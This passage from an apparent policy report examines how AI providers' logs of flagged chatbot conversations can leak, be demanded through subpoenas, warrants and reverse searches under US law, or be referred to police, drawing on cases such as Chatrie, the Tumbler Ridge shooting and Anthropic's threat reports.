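A provider could argue that these leaks happened because basic security was missing, and that a properly protected log would be safe. This argument has some merit. DeepSeek's database had no password, Vastaamo had not encrypted its notes, and CommuteAir had put a federal watchlist on a test server. Encryption would have made a copied Vastaamo database unreadable to anyone without the key.

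But encryption helps less when an attacker takes over an account or program that is allowed to read the data. Reviewers need flagged conversations in plain text, and so does any software that compares new misuse with old. Encrypting messages on their way to a server also does not protect them once they are stored there in readable form. Muah.ai had assured users that their communications were encrypted, according to Deccan Herald's *AI girlfriend site hacked, user fantasies stolen*, but the hacker still obtained readable prompts.

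Well-funded companies can be hacked too. In September 2026 the security firm Hacktron AI disclosed that its researchers had used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. From there they reached OpenAI's code repository, less than 72 hours after discovering the flaw, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). They reported the flaw to OpenAI, which responded promptly and paid them a reward. OpenAI may guard user conversations more closely than code, but the episode shows that an outsider can gain an employee's access.

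Access limits can reduce the damage from a hijacked account. At DHS, most users of the systems that hold watchlist data can see only the records of the traveller they are inspecting. This makes it difficult for a single employee, or a thief with that employee's password, to copy the whole list. An AI provider could apply the same rule to its reviewers. DHS also restricts editing. In March 2022, only 16 of one system's 85,651 active users could edit watchlist entries. That restriction prevents tampering but not leaks, since the other users can still read the data. The inspector general did not independently test whether the watchlist data was fully secure.

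The department's passwords, training and viewing rules also applied only inside DHS, and the no-fly list leaked from an airline, CommuteAir. In *No-Fly List Exposed*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) described the leak as the problem with having to give "your secret list to lots of people". He had long assumed that every major government that wanted the list already had it, because the TSA gave copies to every airline.

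AI providers distribute their records less widely than that, and no provider is known to share its whole log with outsiders, but providers do share extracts. They send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and hand data to the police, and a court may order them to give conversations to an opponent in a lawsuit. Contractors may hold related data, as Persona does with identity documents for Anthropic. Storing records with business customers instead would avoid a single large target, but each customer would then have to protect its own records.

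Each recipient of a copy has its own security and deletion schedule. The copy that Google gave the police helped one of the wrongly reported fathers recover some of his files, but it also left his data where Google could neither secure nor delete it.

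## Who can force a provider to hand over the log?

In the United States, police, intelligence agencies, state attorneys general and opponents in a lawsuit can all demand records from an AI provider. What they must show first depends mainly on whether they want a user's account details or the text of conversations. The publicly known demands have been for ordinary chats or particular accounts, not a provider's whole flagged-query log, but the same legal tools would work on flagged conversations.

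### The routes in US law

A subpoena is the easiest demand to make. It is a written order to produce records, and a prosecutor or agency can often issue one without a judge's approval. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), a subpoena is enough to obtain "non-content" data, which includes the user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history. These details reveal little about what someone asked, but they can connect an anonymous username to a real person.

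OpenAI requires a search warrant or its equivalent before it hands over the conversations themselves. To get a warrant, the police must convince a judge that there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. The warrant must also specify what they may search for, a requirement known as particularity. Anthropic's policy groups subpoenas and warrants together in the phrase "a validly issued subpoena or warrant", and EFF has said that the company could be more precise about when it insists on a warrant.

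Both companies promise to tell users about government demands, with exceptions. OpenAI tells them before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which a warning could endanger someone. If a court has imposed a gag order, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires, when it is too late to object.

In an emergency, an agency can ask for data without a court order. It must explain to OpenAI what the danger is, why there is no time for legal process and how the data would help. OpenAI may then disclose the data if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. It can also refuse. OpenAI reported that it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

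A preservation request stops the provider from deleting data while the police seek a warrant, but doesn't give them the data. OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days and extend this by another 90 if the police ask. A conversation normally deleted after 30 days could therefore be kept for six months. OpenAI says only that it may tell the user about such a request "when circumstances warrant".

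National security demands are the hardest for outsiders to track. The government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain conversations and account data. It can also use a national security letter to request limited information about a user's identity. Secrecy rules commonly prevent the provider from telling the user. Providers can publish the number of demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. Because both ranges start at zero, readers can't tell whether either company received any.

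People involved in a lawsuit can seek logs through civil discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other and sometimes from outsiders. Someone who wants an opponent's chats would normally ask the opponent for them first. OpenAI (2026) says it may object to a subpoena if the person has not exhausted that option. It accepts US civil demands only if they come from one of two California courts or a California court has endorsed them. It promises to notify users before disclosure "where legally possible and appropriate".

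These rules don't clearly cover safety scores. OpenAI describes content as text or files that go into or come out of its services. A classifier's score doesn't fit that description, and it isn't an account detail like a name or a payment card. US law defines the contents of a communication to include information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". A high score for chemical weapons arguably fits that definition, because it reveals what the conversation was about. But a prosecutor could argue that the score is the provider's own business record and that a subpoena is enough to obtain it. The distinction would matter most if the provider had deleted the text and kept only the score.

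### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in the 1980s to protect messages that companies hold for their customers. The act limits what companies may disclose if they carry electronic communications, or if they store or process data for the public. These include email services, phone companies, social networks and cloud storage providers. The government generally needs a warrant to obtain the contents of communications from these companies.

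It is unclear whether this law covers chatbots, because a prompt goes to the provider's own computer instead of to another person. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, a lecture published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Pfefferkorn argues that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. They have also treated some search queries and completed web forms as the contents of communications. Pfefferkorn concludes that prompts and replies are contents too, and that the government therefore needs a warrant to get them.

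The government seems to agree, at least in one case. A federal agent applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025 cited the act's provisions on stored communications. Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers at a 2026 conference agreed that many chatbot providers probably fall under the act, but acknowledged that a court might disagree because the act's definitions are technical and outdated. If a court did, users would have to rely on the Constitution and on the provider's own policy, which the provider can change. They might also lose some protection in civil cases, since the act limits what litigants can obtain directly from a provider (Colorado Lawyer, *From Prompt to Production*, 2026).

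Even if the act applies, it offers limited help to someone whose chats the police obtained unlawfully, because it has no provision of its own for keeping the evidence out of court.

### How often governments ask

Governments made 37 requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, about 21 times as many. The table covers four of the five half-years in that period. The figures come from OpenAI's first report for 2024, its later reports and its *Trust & transparency* page.

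| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI does not grant every request for user data it receives. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests and 83% of content requests. A single request can cover more than one account. The 146 non-content requests that led to disclosure in that period involved 307 accounts.

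Anthropic received far fewer requests. It reported none of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half, the latest period for which it had published a report by July 2026, it received 20 non-content requests, two content requests and seven preservation requests. It disclosed data in response to both content requests and seven of the non-content ones. The two content requests covered eight accounts.

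Requests are still rare for services of this size. More than a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI received roughly one request per million of these users in the first half of 2026. These counts exclude national security demands and the far more numerous child-abuse reports that the company files without a request. They also don't show how many requests concerned conversations that OpenAI had flagged.

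Requests can increase quickly once investigators learn that a company has useful data. In 2016, Google received its first demand for data on everyone near a crime scene. It received 982 such demands in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### Searches that start without a suspect

In a reverse search, the police start with a clue and ask a company to identify everyone who matches it, whereas in an ordinary search they already have a suspect and look for evidence about that person. The two common kinds are geofence warrants, which cover everyone in a certain place at a certain time, and keyword warrants, which cover everyone who searched for certain words.

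The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes how a geofence warrant works. In May 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras recorded him apparently talking on a phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data for 19 users. The police picked nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including places outside that area. Google then named three people, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

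Most of the people whose data the police received were never charged, and some of the data was sensitive. Three of the nine users had travelled to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson noted that the police had originally wanted further data on all 19 users. They narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

Keyword warrants work in a similar way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). If someone burgles 123 Main Street, the police can use one to ask Google who searched for that address beforehand. Google checks billions of search records for the phrase and often includes longer queries that contain it, such as "condos at 123 Main Street". It removes the account identifiers, and the police decide which results look relevant before they learn any names.

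The police could use the same method on a chatbot. After a poisoning, for example, they could demand the name of everyone who had asked about the poison in the previous month. A flagged-query log would make the search easier, because the police could ask for every account in the area that the classifier had flagged for dangerous chemistry and wouldn't have to guess how the poisoner had phrased the question. No demand of this kind is publicly known, but a provider that stores flags by category and account could probably answer one.

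Most people on such a list, like most people in the full log, would probably be harmless, even if the demand covered only one city and one month. The police might also be slower to rule anyone out because they would already know that an AI company had considered each person's conversation suspicious.

OpenAI's policy should prevent this kind of search, because it requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". But OpenAI could change the policy, and a court might order the company to comply with a broader demand.

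### The 2025 Homeland Security warrant

A federal warrant to OpenAI in 2025 started with ChatGPT prompts instead of a name. The press called it a reverse request for prompts, but the warrant sought information about only one user.

A warrant described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) required OpenAI to disclose a ChatGPT user's names, login details, IP addresses and other identifying information. Homeland Security Investigations, a federal law enforcement agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse material. The man had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT conversations, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*, and had shared the replies. The warrant used that prompt, its approximate date of 18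 April 2025 and the replies to specify his account.

OpenAI apparently supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government has arrested a suspect. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited. The search was very unlikely to identify the wrong person, because the account had to match both a specific prompt and long, distinctive replies. By contrast, a demand for everyone who had searched for a street address could identify a pizza delivery driver as well as an arsonist.

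The question about Sherlock Holmes was harmless, and OpenAI answered this warrant by finding the account in ordinary chat records about five months old, not in a flagged-query log. The case suggests that OpenAI can trace a prompt to an account. If so, it could probably also list everyone who entered a similar prompt.

### What Chatrie means for chats

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had searched Chatrie's data within the meaning of the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. People have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location, even when a company stores the data and the police want only two hours of it. The police therefore normally need a warrant.

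The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s. Under this rule, the Constitution does not stop the government from obtaining information that people have voluntarily given to a business, such as a bank. The Court refused to apply the rule to location data, saying that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps, and whether prosecutors could use the evidence even if it was not. The Court also did not decide whether chatbot conversations have the same protection as location data.

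There is a good argument that saved chats should get the same protection as location records. The Court compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. Saved chats are similar, since users can reread them and can usually delete them. Chats may also reveal more than a person's movements do. A chat could explain why someone went to a clinic, when location records might show only the visit. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) argues that prompts and search terms both reveal private life and deserve the same protection.

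The main counterargument is that people send prompts to a chatbot because they want the provider's system to read and answer them. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, interpret the decision as a two-part test of whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Chats easily meet the first part. On the second, a court could decide that people who ask a company's chatbot a question do want the company to see or use it. A user could reply that wanting a computer to answer a question is different from wanting staff to read it.

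The dissenting justices would probably reject the claim to privacy. Justice Alito argued that Chatrie had chosen to use Google's service and that Google had warned users it might share their data with the police. AI providers' policies contain similar warnings. An opinion in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a Pennsylvania case about keyword searches, relied on the similar reasoning that people voluntarily send information to a company each time they enter a search. In *People v. Seymour*, a case about a fatal arson, Colorado's Supreme Court instead found that a keyword warrant involved a search under the state constitution, but it considered that search reasonable because its terms were narrow.

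Flagged-query logs may have weaker protection than ordinary chat history. The Supreme Court emphasised that Google users could view and edit their location records. AI users normally can't see or edit their safety scores, and the provider may keep flagged text after they delete the chat. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would have protected Chatrie's location records as his personal property. It would be hard to describe a provider's safety score as the user's property.

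But records can be protected even when people don't control them. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 decision it mainly relied on, the Court protected phone companies' records of which cell towers a customer's phone had used, even though most customers don't know those records exist.

Even if chats have constitutional protection, courts will still have to decide when a reverse search is valid. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that a geofence warrant was too general, because Google had to search the records of 592 million accounts without knowing whom it was looking for. A prosecutor could argue that searching a flagged-query log is narrower, since the log covers far fewer people. But a flag usually gives little reason to connect a person with a particular crime.

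At the hearing in *Chatrie*, Justice Kavanaugh suggested that a geofence warrant might be valid if everyone in the area could provide evidence, either as a suspect or as a witness. That reasoning fits prompts poorly, because asking a chatbot about poison does not make someone a witness to a poisoning in the way that standing near a bank can make someone a witness to a robbery.

A ruling that a warrant was invalid might not help the user much. Courts often admit evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. For that reason, Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the decision, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Excluding evidence also does little for someone whose name was on the list but whom prosecutors never charged.

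### What courts have done in lawsuits

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so *Chatrie* offers little protection in a lawsuit between private parties. The largest known demand for chatbot conversations came from The New York Times and other news organisations, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement.

In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all consumer ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted. The order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days. EFF criticised it for disregarding the privacy of more than 300 million people who had nothing to do with the case. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold those it had already saved.

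The news organisations also obtained access to some of the conversations. OpenAI first proposed giving them a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions it held, but later tried to provide only those containing search terms related to their work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this because other conversations could also be relevant to OpenAI's defence. On 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld the order to hand over all 20 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

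Judge Sidney Stein acknowledged that users had a privacy interest but considered it weaker than that of people whose phone calls are secretly recorded, because users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists the reduced sample among the safeguards the court relied on. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that OpenAI also had to remove identifying information and that only the newspapers' lawyers and expert analysts could see the data. Lawyers told Bloomberg there was almost no risk of anyone being identified in this case.

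Those safeguards might not work as well for flagged queries. The newspapers don't need to know who wrote a prompt to pursue a copyright case, but in a lawsuit over a death or a divorce, the user's identity could be the main reason for requesting the record.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal fraud case, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents the defendant had created with Claude to prepare for his case. The judge noted that Claude had told the government it was not a lawyer, according to Futurism's *Mum's The Word*. In response to the ruling, at least one law firm changed its contract to warn clients that sharing privileged communications with a chatbot could waive the privilege.

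In a private lawsuit, by contrast, New York state judge Rhonda Fischer blocked a subpoena for a person's ChatGPT records, ruling that they were legal research and work product, meaning material prepared for litigation. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes the decision as one of the first on this question. The ruling would not help most people in a flagged-query log, because a question about nerve agents or hacking is rarely part of preparing a lawsuit.

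### When the provider is the one under investigation

Investigators may also want a flagged-query log to find out what the provider knew. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced subpoenas to OpenAI as part of a criminal investigation into the company. A student accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025 had discussed weapons, ammunition and busy times on campus with ChatGPT.

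Uthmeier's office had already reviewed those conversations. It now wanted OpenAI's policies, internal training materials and information about how the company cooperates with the police, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida attorney general issues subpoenas in ChatGPT probe over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime and had only provided information widely available online.

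Uthmeier said he would examine "who knew what". If OpenAI had flagged a conversation before an attack, the flag would be important evidence of what the company knew, and so would a reviewer's decision to dismiss it. Records that a provider keeps for safety can therefore expose it to legal claims, so investigators and victims' families have a reason to demand those records.

Legal demands for records can be very broad. A subpoena to OpenAI from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defines a document as any record "of whatever nature", including drafts and annotated copies. That definition would include a stored safety score or a reviewer's note on any subject the subpoena covers.

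### A stricter rule in Ireland

OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. Except in emergencies, this company requires a judge-authorised order before it gives user data to the Irish authorities. It requires one even for account details, which OpenAI's American company will disclose in response to a subpoena. European data-protection law also limits what companies may keep and share.

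Police from other countries must generally ask the Irish authorities for help through formal agreements between governments. OpenAI says it may respond directly to a foreign demand if this is consistent with Irish and EU law and with human rights standards. American police will therefore find it harder to obtain a German user's flagged conversation than an American's, even if the same classifier flagged both.

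### How Google stopped answering geofence demands

A provider can't hand over data it no longer has. Pfefferkorn suggests that AI companies should learn from Google, which found a technical way to avoid geofence warrants after these had grown to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. AI providers could not copy the whole approach, because if they stored flagged conversations only on users' devices, an attacker could delete them.

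In 2023 Google announced that it would reduce the default storage period for location history from 18 months to three. This would cut stored data by about five-sixths for users who kept the default settings. Google also said it would move the data from its own servers to users' devices, where people could still look up where they had been. By July 2025 it had done so, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer respond to geofence warrants for location history.

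## When do providers pass flagged conversations to the police unasked?

A provider can also give a conversation to the police without being asked, a practice known as proactive referral. Providers say they do this to prevent serious harm, but none of the six large American providers publishes the specific criteria it uses to decide when to refer a conversation.

US law mostly leaves the decision to the company. The Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, lets a provider voluntarily disclose a conversation in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, and in a few other situations, such as to protect its own rights or property. The act does not require providers to report anyone, as Cheon, Joo and colleagues explain in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026). In the two best-known cases, OpenAI did not report a user who later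 killed eight people, and Anthropic reported a woman who said she had been using its chatbot as a diary.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in western Canada, over conversations about gun violence. After human reviewers considered the case, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral at the time.

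Survivors and teachers who are suing OpenAI allege that executives overruled internal safety warnings, as Qureshi reported in *Tumbler Ridge School Shooting Victims Hit OpenAI With 30 Lawsuits* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and O'Leary's letter mentions the human review but no internal dispute.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

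When the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its checks for returning banned users had missed her. OpenAI then gave the second account to the police.

O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers questioned the company. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user might be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of how sensitive the scanning software should be.

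Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in a federal court in California. In September, school staff, students and others filed another 30, as Chiang reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province has also sued the company. By 18 September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the victims' and families' cases, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

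### Would better records have prevented it?

Keeping records for longer would probably have made no difference. OpenAI found the conversations in time, and eight months after the ban it could still identify the account and judge that it met the new criteria, so the company had evidently kept enough information. If anything failed, it was the decision in June. Cheon and colleagues likewise conclude that the case depended on the threshold for a referral.

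If OpenAI had linked the second account to the banned user, reviewers could have read the new conversations alongside the old ones and perhaps seen a clearer plan. O'Leary does not say when Van Rootselaar opened that account or what she wrote there, so outsiders can't tell how likely this was. Just closing the second account might have achieved little, since closing the first one did not stop her.

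Old records could also have been useful if OpenAI had reviewed its past bans each time it changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so some of the changes probably came before the killings. She did not say whether these included the change that would have caught this account, or whether OpenAI rechecked any old cases. Being able to recheck past bans is the best argument the case offers for keeping flagged text, but it also means that a person whom reviewers decided not to report under one standard could be reported under a later one for as long as the record exists.

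Even a quick referral might not have saved anyone. The police would have had eight months' notice, but perhaps no target or date, and nobody knows how they would have responded.

### The Florida arrest

Seven months after the killings in Canada, Anthropic did report a user. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages and sent them to a human review team, which reported them, according to the arrest report that Constantin describes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

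Prosecutors charged her on 30 September under Florida Statute 836.10, which covers written and electronic threats of killing, injury, terrorism or a mass shooting. The offence is a felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). The court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, the hearing where defendants normally enter a plea, for 2 November. The latest reports mention no conviction.

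According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the offence requires a person to send or post the threat in a way that lets another person view it. The prosecution may struggle to prove this. Prosecutors could argue that Anthropic's staff were able to read the messages and did. The defence could reply that she was writing to a computer program and expected no human reader. If access by a provider's staff were enough, someone who wrote a violent fantasy in an online document and never showed it to anyone might also be committing a crime.

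The same problem arises under the US Constitution. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would take the words as threatening. Recklessness is harder to show if the speaker thought nobody would see the words.

Whether Anthropic was right to call the police doesn't depend on whether the woman committed a crime, because a reviewer who reads about a named target and a new gun has good reason to worry either way. The public evidence doesn't show whether she intended to attack anyone, so the case can't be counted as either a prevented shooting or a false alarm.

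### Threats against Anthropic itself

On a Friday in August 2026, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the police the following Tuesday. He told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by 4 September, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the safeguards had worked as intended.

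Anthropic reported threats against its staff to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to police records reviewed by the Standard and described in The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In five cases, the user had made the threat to Claude or in a customer-support chat. Each time, Anthropic gave the police identifying information such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses.

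Anthropic's staff doubted some of these threats. On 29 July a user told Claude they would bring plastic explosives to the company's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the threat to the police the next day, and its analyst told them he did not consider it credible. In the August case, the employee who spoke to the police said he was not worried for his safety but that the company wanted the incident documented.

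A third user, in Oklahoma, was angry about a refund and wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol. Although Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma, one of its security employees considered the threat credible, partly because a background check had turned up a history of violence. The man told the Standard that Anthropic had been right to report him and that he still had his account.

Anthropic has also contacted the FBI about a man in South Korea who threatened its headquarters. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026).

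Like anyone else, a company that receives a threat may call the police. The danger can be real. Within days of the August messages, guards at Anthropic's office intercepted a man who was saying that one of its executives would die. But a report does little to prevent an attack if it is made days after the threat, or by someone who doubts it. It mainly creates a second record, in police files, that Anthropic cannot delete if the user turns out to have been joking.

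Anthropic also keeps its own list. In July it told The Wall Street Journal that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and the newspaper found that the company was already tracking several of the people it reported, according to The American Prospect. Anthropic did not say in that statement whether flagged Claude conversations can put someone on the list.

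### What the companies' policies reveal

Users can learn about police referrals only from what companies publish. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected published documents for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and analysed 27 of them, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices. They assumed that a provider should use a conversation only to answer the user, and must justify any other use. They then drew up eight criteria for a justified referral, based partly on American rules about when therapists, doctors and email companies may break confidentiality.

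The criteria have three levels. A referral that fails a "required" criterion cannot be justified. One that fails a "presumptive" criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published beforehand. A "recommended" criterion gives users extra protection.

| Criterion | Level | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The harm threatens life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referral to such harm |
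| The harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referral to imminent harm |
| The target is identifiable | Presumptive | No company required this |
| A human decides, using facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts matter | Required | Only OpenAI said that humans decide; none published the deciding facts |
| Police receive only cases of risk to others, not self-harm | Recommended | Only OpenAI stated this |
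| The company hands over no more than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft said it limits the amount |
| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish its author | Recommended | Outside the companies' control, so not scored |
| The company publishes its criteria and process beforehand, and tells the user after a referral | First part required, second recommended | Only OpenAI described both criteria and process; none promised to tell the user |

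The exception to the imminence and target requirements covers conversations that reveal concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, but no date or victim. A human must also have confirmed that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of doing so. The Florida messages named a target and mentioned a gun, but the news reports mention no date, so that referral might have depended on this exception.

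OpenAI's good results depend on a disputable choice by Cheon and colleagues, who gave its safety notice priority over its privacy policy because the notice is more specific. The notice limits referral to imminent and credible risks to others, but the privacy policy also allows OpenAI to share data with governments to protect rights and property. No company explains which of its documents takes precedence. If the privacy policy does, OpenAI has not narrowed its referrals at all.

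Anthropic's documents raise a similar problem. Its privacy policy lets it share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property". *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with the company's page on government requests, where Anthropic promises to require a warrant or subpoena except in emergencies. The post argues that the policy is the binding text and that companies under pressure tend to rely on the binding text.

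The three evaluators all co-wrote the study. They worked independently and all agreed on 41 of 48 final judgments, but they were following guidelines the team had written, so their agreement shows only that they applied the guidelines consistently. The study also covers what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic's documents, for instance, do not promise human review before a referral, yet human reviewers read the messages in the Florida case.

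### Should providers have a duty to warn?

In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

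*Tarasoff meets the AI age* (Lior 2026, summarised by Cheon and colleagues) proposes that AI companies could owe a similar duty, applied narrowly and case by case. A provider may be the only one who knows about a planned attack, and the victim has no way to find out. Therapists have to act on a serious threat even though they promise their patients confidentiality. AI companies have made no comparable professional promise, so they seem to have even less excuse for silence. Once a human reviewer has read a specific threat, calling the police also takes little effort and could save a life.

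The opposing case is that providers know much less about their users than therapists know about their patients. A therapist is trained to judge danger, can ask questions and usually sees the patient more than once. A reviewer reads text from a stranger, who may be writing a novel, making a joke or venting anger. A therapist has a few dozen patients, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users, so even a small error rate could send the police to many harmless people. Fear of being reported may also stop people from asking for help.

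The argument for a duty to report depends heavily on how often reviewers are wrong, and the companies have published no error rates for referrals. Without those rates, the argument is strongest where a reviewer has read a serious threat against an identifiable person. California's current law on therapists is similarly limited to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

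A duty that narrow might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent plan. A broader duty would be more likely to catch such cases, but companies would have to predict violence from disturbing conversations, where they are most likely to make mistakes. *Tarasoff* is also an awkward precedent for reporting people to the police, since the psychologist in that case did report his patient and it did not save Tatiana Tarasoff. The court ruled on a duty to protect the victim, which may require warning the victim directly.

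### What the law requires now

American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, whether or not a child is in immediate danger. Federal law allows them to report threats of violence but doesn't require it. OpenAI's promises to Canada after Tumbler Ridge were voluntary and made in a letter, so the company can revise them.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to promptly tell the authorities if they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether a private chat with an AI model counts as hosted content.

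Researchers have proposed limits on any wider duty. De Mello Barreto (2025), whom Cheon and colleagues also discuss, would combine a legal duty to monitor and report misuse with independent oversight and limits on how much data companies collect and what anyone may use it for. Cheon and colleagues want legislatures to require a judge's approval before the state punishes a user for the reported conversation itself. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. In the Florida case, a judge would have had to review the messages before they could support the threat charge.

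Mandatory reporting of violent threats might lead to the same problems as the child-abuse reporting system, where Grossman and colleagues (2024) documented low-quality reports and overloaded police. Reports of threats could be even harder to sort, because the police would have to work out what a person intended from words alone.

### How liability encourages reporting and record-keeping

Even without a reporting law, the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits give providers a financial reason to report more people. Suppose a provider expects to lose L dollars if it stays silent about a user who then kills someone, and C dollars if it makes a report, mostly in staff time and bad publicity. If p is the probability that the user is dangerous, reporting is cheaper whenever:

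p × L > C

With invented figures of $50 million for L and $5,000 for C, the provider would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Among users at that threshold, 9,999 out of 10,000 would be harmless. A police visit or an arrest could seriously harm those people, but the provider has no financial reason to consider that harm unless they can sue it too.

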